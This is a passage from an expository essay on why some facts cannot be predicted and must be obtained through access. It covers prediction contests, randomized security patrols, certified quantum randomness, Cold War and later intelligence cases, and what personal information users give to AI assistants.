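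The 160 teams with valid entries used many methods, including machine learning. Their scores were R² values, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error is just 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The errors depended much more on the family than on the method.

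Ian Lundberg and colleagues investigated the reasons in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They started from a standard way of splitting the error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X is the data about a family and f(X) is the prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f(X))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-f(X)\right)^2\right]$$

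The first term on the right is the *irreducible error*, the variation in outcomes among families with identical data. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the average of p(1 − p). The second term is the *learning error*, which arises because the method has not found the best prediction from the data. A better method or more families to learn from would reduce only the learning error.

Interviews with 40 of the families revealed several sources of prediction error. Some important events happened after the children turned nine, when the data ended, and the survey had missed some circumstances and measured others poorly. Many families also had combinations of circumstances too rare for an algorithm to learn from.

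The error is irreducible only for someone limited to X, so the name "irreducible" is misleading. Asking about circumstances the survey missed could reduce some of it, but no question asked at age nine could reveal an accident at age 12. The interviews don't show how much of the error is of each kind. The contest is therefore good evidence that a life can be largely unpredictable even from thousands of survey answers, but it doesn't show how well someone with much better data could predict it.

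### Intentions before and after a decision

If a president has not decided whether to send troops, she has no intention for a spy to discover. The spy can learn what might shape her decision, such as her past choices, her advisers and the pressures on her, and use it to estimate how likely she is to send troops. Anyone who wants to know the decision itself has to wait for it or try to influence it.

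Brain scans can detect some decisions shortly before people are aware of making them. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they liked. Brain activity up to ten seconds before the conscious decision predicted the button with about 60% accuracy. If both buttons are equally likely, such a prediction provides about 0.03 bits of information. Predicting a choice weeks ahead is much harder, and may be impossible if chaos in the brain affects behavior.

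Once someone has made a decision, there is a fact to discover, even if they have told nobody. Georg Elser, the carpenter who planted a bomb in a Munich beer hall, worked alone and kept his plan to himself, so no intercepted message could have revealed it. But he had stolen explosives and spent more than 30 nights hollowing out a pillar near the speaker's platform. A search of the pillar could have exposed him, whereas a decision that needs no preparation leaves no such evidence.

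An investigator can also question the person, but people are poor at recognizing lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Brain scans can reveal some private intentions in the laboratory. In 2007, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked volunteers to decide secretly whether to add or subtract two numbers, and identified the choice with up to 71% accuracy. The researchers knew there were only two options, and the volunteers cooperated. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories that people heard or imagined, after training a decoder on many hours of scans of each person. Volunteers could defeat the decoder by silently doing something else, such as naming animals. Researchers can't yet use such methods to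 learn the plans of an unwilling general in another country.

An intention that someone has told to others or written down is much easier to discover. It can be learned from a record, such as an order or a message, or from a colleague who remembers it. Whoever obtains it still has to check that it is genuine and current. Between November 1939 and May 1940, Hitler set and postponed the date of his attack in the west more than two dozen times. Hans Oster, a German intelligence officer, passed several of the dates to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. The plans were real, but after so many postponements, many Dutch officials had stopped trusting the warnings by the time Oster passed on the final date.

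### Accurate on average, but wrong when it matters

Suppose a country will attack its neighbor in one of the next 100 weeks, and a forecaster gives a probability of 1% every week. This is the right number for someone who has no idea which week it will be. The average Brier score is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.01^2 + 0.99^2}{100} = 0.0099$$

That score is better than the superforecasters' 0.081 on ForecastBench only because attacks are rare. Someone who forecast 0% every week would score 0.01, almost the same. Identifying the week of the attack takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, and the forecaster has supplied none of them.

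The neighbor can still use the forecast to decide how many soldiers to keep at the border, just as an insurer can set prices without knowing whose house will burn down. But to decide when to call up the reserves, the neighbor needs evidence that differs between the week of the attack and other weeks, such as troop movements or a copy of the order.

Past behavior can be especially misleading about the most important decisions, because leaders sometimes act against their habits to achieve surprise. In September 1962, US analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because they believed it had never based such missiles on foreign soil. An attacker who knows how its target makes forecasts can wait for a week when the target expects no attack, or choose the week at random.

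## Random choice as a defense against a better predictor

If an attacker draws the week of an attack by lot, the target's forecasters have no pattern to find, however good they are. *Randomization* means choosing an action with a chance device so that nobody can predict it. Game theorists can calculate how much protection this gives.

### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In the game of *matching pennies*, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them together. One wins a penny if the coins match, and the other wins a penny if they differ. Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" describes a schoolboy who wins all his classmates' marbles at a similar game by judging how cunning each opponent is. A classmate who tossed a coin for every choice would have broken even on average. Nothing in the classmate's mind would have affected the result, so any guess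 the boy made would have had an even chance of being right.

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved a general version of this for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and each has a limited number of options. Let A be a table of the first player's winnings, x the probabilities with which the first player chooses a row, and y the probabilities with which the second player chooses a column. The *minimax theorem* is

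$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{T} A\, y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{T} A\, y$$

On the left, the second player learns x before choosing y. On the right, the first player learns y before choosing x. The average result is the same in both cases. A player who uses the best probabilities (the best *mixed strategy*) therefore secures this result against any opponent, even one who knows the probabilities exactly, as long as the opponent can't see the outcome of the draw.

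### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard must protect two buildings from a single attack. A successful attack causes a loss of 4 at the first building and 1 at the second, while an attack on the guarded building fails. If the guard always stands at the first building, an attacker who predicts this will attack the second, and the loss is 1.

Now suppose the guard stands at the first building with probability p. An attack on the first building then costs 4(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second costs p. Raising p protects one building at the expense of the other, so the worst case is mildest when the two are equal:

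$$4(1-p) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.8$$

The average loss is then 0.8, whichever building the attacker chooses. The guard can't do better against a good attacker, who can cause an average loss of 0.8 by choosing the first building 20% of the time.

| Guard's method | Attacker always goes for the first building | Attacker knows the method | Attacker also sees the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first building | 0 | 1 | 1 |
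| At the first building 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| At the first building 50% of the time | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Correct randomization thus reduces the loss to a perfect predictor by a fifth, a modest gain. If both buildings were worth 4, it would reduce the loss by half. With one guard and 100 such buildings, it would reduce the loss by only 1%, because 99 of them are unguarded at any time.

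### Airport checkpoints and harbor patrols

Researchers call such problems *security games*, and *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) traces them to a hide-and-seek game that von Neumann analyzed. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomize road checkpoints and the routes of bomb-sniffing dogs. Airport safety experts estimated how much harm a successful attack on each target would do, and the program calculated how often to cover it.

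Attacks on airports are so rare that nobody could count how many ARMOR prevented. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), by researchers who worked on the system, internal evaluations led the police to keep using it for ten years. That suggests the police found it useful, but it's weak evidence that ARMOR prevented any attacks.

There is more evidence for PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard began using to schedule patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, compared patrol records from before and after the change. The old schedules had a clear weekly pattern, with few patrols on one day and a peak on another. Under PROTECT the low day disappeared, and crews visited the more valuable targets consistently throughout the week. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent. Crews also began reporting illicit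 activity, with no documented reports before then, even though the Coast Guard had not added any boats.

The patrol records are good evidence that the schedule became harder to predict. The other results are harder to interpret, because there was no comparison port and the crews received new patrol guidance at the same time. Some of the people who built the system also co-wrote the article.

PROTECT assumes that attackers usually prefer better targets but sometimes make mistakes, and it departs from the minimax probabilities to exploit those mistakes. In simulations, this worked better than the minimax strategy against error-prone attackers and when crews missed some of their patrols. But a strategy that relies on an opponent's mistakes gives up part of von Neumann's guarantee, so it would be a poor choice against a much better predictor.

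Both systems assume that attackers watch the patrols and learn the probabilities. When one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss, revealing the probabilities can even help the side that reveals them. In an example by An and colleagues, a player who commits to an even mix of two actions earns 4.5 on average instead of 3, because the commitment changes the opponent's best reply.

Controlled field experiments came later, with a related system called TRUSTS on the Los Angeles Metro. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes them as the largest field evaluation of security games up to then. One of the system's purposes was to catch fare evaders, who are common enough to count. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) finds that researchers have published little on random strategies for physical security in recent years.

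### Why people need a device

During a 60-day test of PROTECT, a user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether the program was broken. It was working properly. With 60 random draws from 24 hours, on average about two hours never come up. People expect random sequences to be more even than they are, and the sequences they invent are also too even.

In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Labs built machines that exploited such habits at matching pennies. David Hagelbarger's, the first, won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people, or 53%, far too many for luck to explain. Claude Shannon then built a simpler one. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how Shannon's machine worked.

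1. The machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the opponent had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether they had switched sides in between.
2. For each situation, it stored what the opponent had done the last two times it came up, which was either to repeat the previous choice or to switch.
3. If the opponent had done the same thing both times, the machine bet that they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

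The two machines played each other several thousand times, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues simulated ten matches of 100 plays, the average result was 55.8 to 44.2. Their own program, which looked for longer patterns, beat both machines. Another modern program, which keeps updating its model of how the player thinks, beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a program for his students that guessed which of two keys they would press next. It was right about 70% of the time, though only about half the time for one student. In matching pennies, a player whose opponent guesses their choices correctly 70% of the time loses an average of 0.4 pennies a round.

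Practice helps some people choose more randomly. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta reported that professional soccer players' choices in 1,417 penalty kicks fit the minimax theory well. But Mark Walker and John Wooders had found in 2001 that top tennis players switch the direction of their serves too often to be random. For someone facing an excellent predictor, using a chance device is much safer than trying to be unpredictable.

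### Sources of randomness

The clerk's ten-sided die would be good enough for the guard, who could stand at the first building on a roll of 0 to 7 and at the second on an 8 or 9. Small flaws in the die would hardly matter. If the guard ended up at the first building 82% of the time instead of 80%, an attacker who knew this could raise the average loss only from 0.8 to 0.82.

Electronic generators can fail less visibly. ScienceAlert's *Physicists Just Achieved 'Perfect Randomness' For The First Time Ever* mentions a 2025 bug in AMD's Zen 5 processors, whose random-number instruction could produce predictable values while reporting success. Statistical tests can't rule out such problems. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a published book of random numbers, whose digits may pass every test but are useless as a key because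 anyone can read them. A quantum generator can also pass the tests while leaking clues to attackers, according to Pogorelec's *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (2026).

If a coin is biased but its tosses are independent, you can still get a fair bit from it with a method due to von Neumann. You toss the coin twice, count heads-tails as 0 and tails-heads as 1, and start again if both tosses match. This works because the two orders are equally likely whatever the bias. But if an opponent may have influenced the coin so that each toss leans slightly toward heads or tails depending on the earlier tosses, no calculation on the results alone can guarantee a fair bit.

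### Certified quantum randomness

*Randomness amplification* uses quantum physics to get around this. Kulikov and colleagues at ETH Zurich achieved it with two superconducting devices 30 meters apart, and Nature published their results in 2026. The method relies on a *Bell test*, which works like a game.

1. Each device receives a random bit and has to answer with a bit before any signal from the other could arrive, even at the speed of light.
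2. The devices win if their answers match, except when both received a 1. Then they win if their answers differ.
3. Answers fixed in advance can be right for at most three of the four possible pairs of bits, so the devices could win at most 75% of the time.
4. Devices that share a quantum link called entanglement can win up to about 85%. The Zurich devices won about 78%, so at least some of their answers could not have existed beforehand for anyone to learn.

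The devices played 1.34 billion rounds in about nine hours. The researchers distilled the answers into 20,431,465 bits that, except with a probability of one in a trillion, are as good as perfectly random. This holds even if an opponent built the quantum devices, and even if someone could have guessed each incoming bit correctly 50.75% of the time. The researchers still had to trust the generators that supplied those bits and the equipment that recorded the answers.

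Another method lets a customer check randomness from a distant quantum computer. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) sent random calculations over the internet to Quantinuum's 56-qubit machine. It returned each answer in 2.15 seconds on average, whereas Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate each calculation. The team checked 1,522 of the 30,010 answers on supercomputers and certified 71,313 bits of entropy, assuming an opponent with at most four times Frontier's power.

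Here the guarantee depends on quantum computers being hard to simulate. With a fast enough new simulation method, a dishonest supplier could fake the answers on an ordinary computer and know them all in advance. The team considered only a limited range of cheating strategies and acknowledges that its assumptions rule out immediate practical use.

A follow-up on a 98-qubit machine left much less time for cheating. Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, withheld the last part of each calculation until the machine was ready to measure the result. The answer came back 30 milliseconds later on average. Light travels 9,000 kilometers in that time, so anyone faking the answer had to be within 4,500 kilometers. Faking has to be infeasible only during the experiment, because a faster algorithm discovered later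 would not reveal the bits.

Some uses need randomness that everyone can see. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a public service that publishes 512 certified random bits at a time. It succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts in its first 40 days. Its numbers could decide a lottery or choose which companies to audit, since nobody could know them beforehand. They couldn't be used to hide the guard, because the attacker could read them too.

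For most guards, rolling a die in private offers practically the same protection as these experiments. Certification matters more when the parties distrust each other or suspect the equipment.

### Limits of a hidden draw

The draw has to stay hidden until the guard has acted on it. If the attacker learns it every day, the average loss rises to 1.6, which is worse than the loss of 1 from always guarding the first building. In this example, randomizing stops being worthwhile if more than a quarter of the draws leak.

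An attacker may be able to learn the draw by waiting to see where the guard stands. In that case, the guard has to draw again and move before the attacker can strike. Even without seeing the guard, an attacker who tries the first building every day has an 89% chance of finding it unguarded at least once in ten days, if failed attempts carry no penalty.

Randomizing also means sometimes giving up the best single action. If an unsophisticated attacker always targets the more valuable building, a guard who always stands there loses nothing, while one who randomizes loses 0.8 on average. Randomizing guarantees the same average result against any opponent, including those who would have been easy to beat.

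A random draw hides which option someone chose, but the opponent may still know what the options were. The Allied landings in France in 1944 required a low tide around dawn and a moonlit night, and only about three days in early June were suitable. Anyone who knew the requirements and had a tide table could have listed those days, and drawing lots among them would have hidden at most 1.6 bits of information. Adding options increases the uncertainty only if the planner is willing to use them.

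### Influence and tampering

Von Neumann's theorem assumes that the opponent can't affect the draw, the player or the payoffs. A much more intelligent opponent might therefore stop trying to predict the choice and interfere with it instead.

Eddie Tipton, a security director for an association of US state lotteries, made some draws predictable by secretly adding code to the association's random-number generators. On a few dates each year, the code limited the winning combinations to a few hundred that he could work out in advance. He and his associates won prizes in several states before investigators caught him.

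Tipton's case is a serious objection to relying on a random-number generator that an opponent could reach. But he needed access to the machines, and reasoning about honest draws could not have given him the numbers. Randomization forces a better predictor to seek access or influence, which the defender can make harder to get. For example, two people who don't work together could each secretly choose a digit, reveal both at the same moment and use the last digit of the sum. If either picks at random and keeps the digit secret until then, the other can't control or predict the result.

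The person who has to obey the draw is harder to protect. Someone who rolls an 8 must leave the more valuable building unguarded, and a persuasive adviser could easily convince them to roll again. If they reroll whenever this happens, they will always guard the more valuable building, and the attacker can safely go for the other one.

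## Secrets obtained by spies, defectors and reconnaissance

A fact that nobody can predict or deduce may still be visible to a camera or written in a document that somebody can steal. *Access* means being able to observe a fact or read a record of it. Governments have declassified enough Cold War files that we can compare what analysts concluded before they had access with what they learned afterward.

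### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. US analysts could track the test flights but couldn't see most of the country, where missiles might be being deployed. In December they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

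By February 1960 the forecast for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200 Soviet launchers. The low figure was based on the assumption that one factory was building the missiles, and the high figure on the assumption that two were, according to an internal history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of mass production, and CIA analysts had accepted his claim as fact.

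That spring, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The Air Force replied that the United States had not looked in the right places, which also fit the data. Inlow reported that doubling or tripling the number of analysts would probably not speed up progress much over the next year or two.

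In August 1960 a satellite from the secret Corona program brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. By September 1961 the United States had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many of the suspected sites had turned out empty. Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had told American and British officers that the missile gap was a hoax. The CIA did not consider his word enough by itself, but the photographs supported it.

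| Date of estimate | Main estimate of ICBM launchers in 1961 | Air Force's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 |
| Later analysis | 4 | |

In about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller model. The analysts did not know of this decision, and the successful tests they took as a sign of mass deployment were compatible with either choice.

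Estimates made without access were not always this far off. The same photographs supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, although analysts had wrongly believed that these were mobile. The new evidence also improved forecasts. Before the satellites, analysts had forecast 350 to 450 ICBM launchers for mid-1963. The September estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the forecast to between 75 and 125, and the later count was 91.

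The United States turned out to be well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear strength, and a senior Pentagon official announced this in October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Many historians think that exposing Khrushchev's bluff helped persuade him to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, within reach of American cities.

### Cuba in 1962

US agencies knew by September 1962 that Soviet weapons were arriving in Cuba. They believed that Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government and understood that an offensive base might provoke the American invasion he was trying to prevent. The first medium-range missiles were already on the island when the agencies issued their estimate of September 19, in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They acknowledged that such missiles would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but called deploying them there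 "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and considered a submarine base more likely.

John McCone, the CIA's director, had come to the opposite conclusion in August. He argued that the antiaircraft missiles arriving in Cuba made most sense if they were there to protect something more important. McCone was right, but he had much the same evidence as his analysts and could not prove it.

On October 14, a U-2 photographed the missile sites on the first flight over that part of western Cuba in more than five weeks. Penkovsky's documents helped analysts recognize the missiles as SS-4s and work out how soon they could be ready. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), written a few days later, counted eight launchers and sixteen missiles at two sites and warned that they could be fired within 18 hours. It is marked IRONBARK, the code name for Penkovsky's documents.

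The discovery gave President John F. Kennedy about a week to choose a response in private. He announced a naval blockade on October 22, and six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Even with the photographs, American analysts thought there were around 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000. They also did not know that these troops had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they could have used against an invasion.

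### Secrets and mysteries

At the start of 1962, whether Khrushchev would send missiles to Cuba was what Treverton calls a mystery, because Khrushchev did not decide until May. By September the answer was a secret, but the analysts still treated the question partly as one about what a sensible Soviet leader would do.

Sherman Kent, who had overseen the September estimate, defended it in 1964. He argued that the Soviet leaders had misjudged how the United States would react, and that no method of analysis could reliably foresee when an opponent would make such a mistake. This is a fair defense of the reasoning, but it also shows why the agencies needed photographs. Khrushchev's mistake was unlikely given what analysts knew about him, but photographs of the launch sites revealed it.

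Once Kennedy knew about the missiles, he most needed to know how Khrushchev would respond to the blockade. No spy could have found this out on October 22, because Khrushchev had not yet decided. On October 26 he offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

### A radar engineer in Moscow

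Adolf Tolkachev designed radar systems at a Moscow institute and spied for the CIA until his arrest in 1985. Before him, the United States learned about new Soviet aircraft and missiles mainly from satellites and intercepted signals. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) quotes an internal evaluation according to which the CIA had previously obtained such detail on Soviet antiaircraft missile systems only years after their deployment.

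Tolkachev spent more than a year trying to get the CIA to talk to him. He first approached its Moscow chief at a gas station in January 1977, but headquarters feared that he was working for the KGB, which often sent false volunteers to expose American officers. He kept returning with notes, and finally with pages of technical data. An officer telephoned him in March 1978 and first met him on New Year's Day 1979.

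He borrowed secret documents from his institute's library, took them home at lunchtime and photographed them with an ordinary camera clamped to the back of a chair. At one meeting he handed over almost 200 rolls of film. The documents agreed with what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepts, which was good evidence that he was genuine. They also described weapons that were still in development.

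The US Air Force completely changed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its newest fighters because of Tolkachev's documents. Military officials at a CIA seminar in 1979 said that his information had saved them up to five years of research and development. David Hoffman's book about him, *The Billion Dollar Spy*, cites an Air Force estimate that he had saved about $2 billion. These figures are hard to check because they came from agencies that were using the material, and nobody has published a full calculation. The change to the fighter is stronger evidence of the documents' value because it was a specific decision.

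The Soviet Union's choice of radar design was a contingent fact, but it could not be changed as quickly as the date of an attack. In 1980 the CIA calculated that its information about the radars would stay valuable for at least eight to ten years, even if the KGB learned that the CIA had it, because the Soviet Union would need that long to design and deploy replacements.

Tolkachev met CIA officers more than 20 times in Moscow, and the KGB never caught him at a meeting. The officers used disguises and a pop-up dummy to escape surveillance. The KGB probably learned about him from Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had trained to handle the case and then dismissed. Aldrich Ames, another CIA officer, also gave the KGB his name. The Soviet Union executed Tolkachev in 1986.

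### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Before they had any stolen documents, Soviet physicists knew that an atomic bomb might be possible. In 1942 one of them, Georgy Flerov, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work. But the physicists still had to find a working design.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in 1944. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was largely a copy of it. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he confessed in January 1950 after months of conversations with an interrogator.

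That November, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Flerov later said one or two years at most, in an interview described in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The American official had reason to stress the damage and the Soviet physicist had reason to play it down, so their agreement makes the estimate somewhat more credible. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. All three are judgments about what would have happened without Fuchs, which nobody can observe.

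The stolen information helped the Soviet physicists avoid mistaken approaches, but they still had to answer many questions themselves. They also had to check the information, because Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected it might be a Western trick. And as Flerov pointed out, the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and make its own plutonium. Fuchs therefore sped up work that the Soviet Union would very probably have completed anyway. American analysts, by contrast, could not have found the number of Soviet ICBMs through any comparable program of research.

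### Curveball and Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, US agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. United Nations inspectors had left the country nearly four years earlier, and analysts relied heavily on Iraq's history of hiding weapons programs from inspectors. As in the missile gap, they had a plausible explanation for why they weren't seeing more evidence, but they would also have seen little evidence if Iraq had no such weapons.

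American analysts also thought they had a source with inside knowledge of Iraq's biological weapons program. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, had told German intelligence that he had worked on trucks that produced biological weapons. The Germans passed on about 100 reports but didn't let American intelligence officers question him. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used at one site, but analysts explained the wall away as a possible deception. One of the other sources who seemed to confirm his story was a defector whom US military intelligence had already labeled a fabricator.

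US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations in February 2003, and the United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following month. Investigators then found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and that the trucks had never existed. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made up the story to bring down Saddam Hussein.

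In 1995 a better-placed defector, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, truthfully told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. American officials often cited what he revealed about the old programs but seldom mentioned that he said the weapons had been destroyed. His statement could not prove what Iraq had done since then, but it deserved more weight than an untested engineer's account.

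### The warnings to Stalin

Stalin made the opposite mistake in 1941. He believed that Germany would not attack the Soviet Union while still fighting Britain, and that Hitler would make demands before any attack. In December 1940, Hitler had ordered preparations for an invasion, and a Soviet source in Berlin reported this within two weeks.

More warnings followed, including several from Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo who was friendly with the German ambassador. In mid-June a source in the German air ministry reported that preparations were complete and an attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote an obscene note on this report, calling the source a disinformer. Germany invaded on June 22 and destroyed about 1,200 Soviet aircraft on the first day, many of them on the ground.

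Stalin had some reasons to doubt the warnings. Several of the predicted dates had passed without an attack, as had happened with the warnings to the Dutch in 1940. Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war, so its warnings were suspect. German intelligence was also spreading stories that the troops in the east were there to mislead Britain or to pressure Moscow.

How much a report should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would be if it were false. Suppose Stalin gave an attack that summer a 10% chance, and that a source would report one 90% of the time if it was coming. If he thought he would receive such a report 60% of the time even without a planned attack, because of deception and rumor, then the probability after reading it would be

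$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9} \approx 14\%$$

If the rate of false reports of this kind were 5% instead of 60%, a report with the same wording would raise the probability to 67%.

Even reports as weak as the first kind add up if they are independent. Five of them would raise the probability from 10% to about 46%, whereas five copies of the same rumor would raise it only to 14%. Stalin's sources worked in different countries and had different contacts, so one deception was unlikely to explain all their reports. There was also physical evidence. German planes had been photographing Soviet territory for months, and millions of soldiers were gathering at the border.

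A photograph of a launch site is usually harder to fake than a story, which is one reason the pictures from Cuba settled the question quickly. But photographs also need interpretation, as the wall in Iraq shows.

### Finding Iran's leaders in 2025

On June 16, 2025, the fourth day of a war between Israel and Iran, Iran's president and other senior officials met in a bunker deep under a hillside in Tehran. Israel could have guessed that they would meet, but not where or when. In August, The New York Times reported that the officials had arrived in separate cars and left their phones behind because they knew Israel might track them.

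According to the newspaper, Israel found the meeting by hacking the phones of bodyguards waiting outside. Iran had tightened its rules on guards' phones a few days earlier, but Iranian officials said somebody had broken the rules. Israeli aircraft dropped six bombs on the bunker and its entrances. The blasts killed some guards, but all the officials inside survived. President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in July that Israel had tried to kill him by bombing a meeting.

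The attack makes it fairly certain that Israel knew the location. How it knew is less certain, because the account of the phones came largely from anonymous officials. If Israel had an informant among the people who knew about the meeting, it would have had good reason to let Iran blame the phones.

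## What AI assistants are given to read and what people tell them

According to The New York Times, Israel had to hack the guards' phones to find the bunker in Tehran. Many people now willingly give AI assistants access to the same kinds of information, such as their messages, calendars and locations. An assistant with this access can learn contingent facts it could never have worked out by reasoning, including some its user keeps from everyone else.

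### What an assistant can read

A language model's training ends before anyone uses it, and most private documents are not in its training text. For recent or private information, it depends on what it receives during a conversation, including the user's messages, uploaded files and whatever the assistant retrieves from other programs. For example, a lawyer's uploaded negotiation notes may reveal the lowest price her client will accept.

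Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists what the company collects through its assistant Gemini. The list includes prompts, files, photos, screens the user shares, and pages open in the browser. On a phone, it can also include contacts, call and message logs, and whatever is on the screen. Google may also collect data from a remote browser, including screen captures and the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. Users can connect Gemini to other Google services and to outside companies' apps.

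Some of this information belongs to people who never chose to use the assistant. If a user asks Gemini to summarize an email from a friend, Google also processes the friend's information.

Assistants have similar access at work. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code read a project's files to find out what needs changing, and companies connect assistants to their shared documents and internal chats. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, which offered Gemini to about three million military, civilian and contract staff for work that can include sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic had announced versions of Claude for classified government networks in June 2025.

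Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Most of them probably give an assistant far less information than it could technically receive, because someone has to permit each connection to a mailbox or a drive.

### How much people disclose

People also type a lot of personal information into chatbots. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to check 1,242,109 user messages for personal information, and the model flagged 34.5% of them. Much of this information came up in ordinary requests for help with education, money, relationships or health. Users kept disclosing it after their first few conversations.

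People often tell chatbots about their health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found explicit personal health information in 38,165 of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, or about 21%. In 632 conversations, people included a direct identifier such as a patient number. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 51% of conversations about health and more than half of those about mental health contained personal data, and people disclosed more when they treated the chatbot as a companion.

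Some people tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone they know. A student quoted in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) described typing long "brain dumps" into ChatGPT, including fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites research in which even "privacy conscious" participants often revealed sensitive information indirectly. It also mentions users who shared passport numbers.

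*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can also infer facts that a user never states. Someone who asks how to manage insulin on a night shift has probably revealed an illness and a type of job.

These percentages are approximate because they mostly come from automatic classifiers, which can mistake fiction for fact. Researchers who read a sample of 200 messages for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* found riddles written in the first person, which disclose nothing about the user. Anyone searching chat logs for secrets would have the same problem, because an invasion plan written for a novel can look much like one written by a military officer.

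The studies also counted personal information, so they don't show how often people enter trade secrets or government plans. People do sometimes enter such secrets. In 2023, Samsung restricted the use of chatbots after engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. But a few known cases aren't enough to estimate how many of a country's or company's important secrets have reached an AI provider.

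### Who can combine the conversations

Each running copy of a model normally has access only to its own session. If both sides in a lawsuit ask Claude for advice, one copy may be given the plaintiff's plans and another the defendant's, but neither copy has access to what the other was given.

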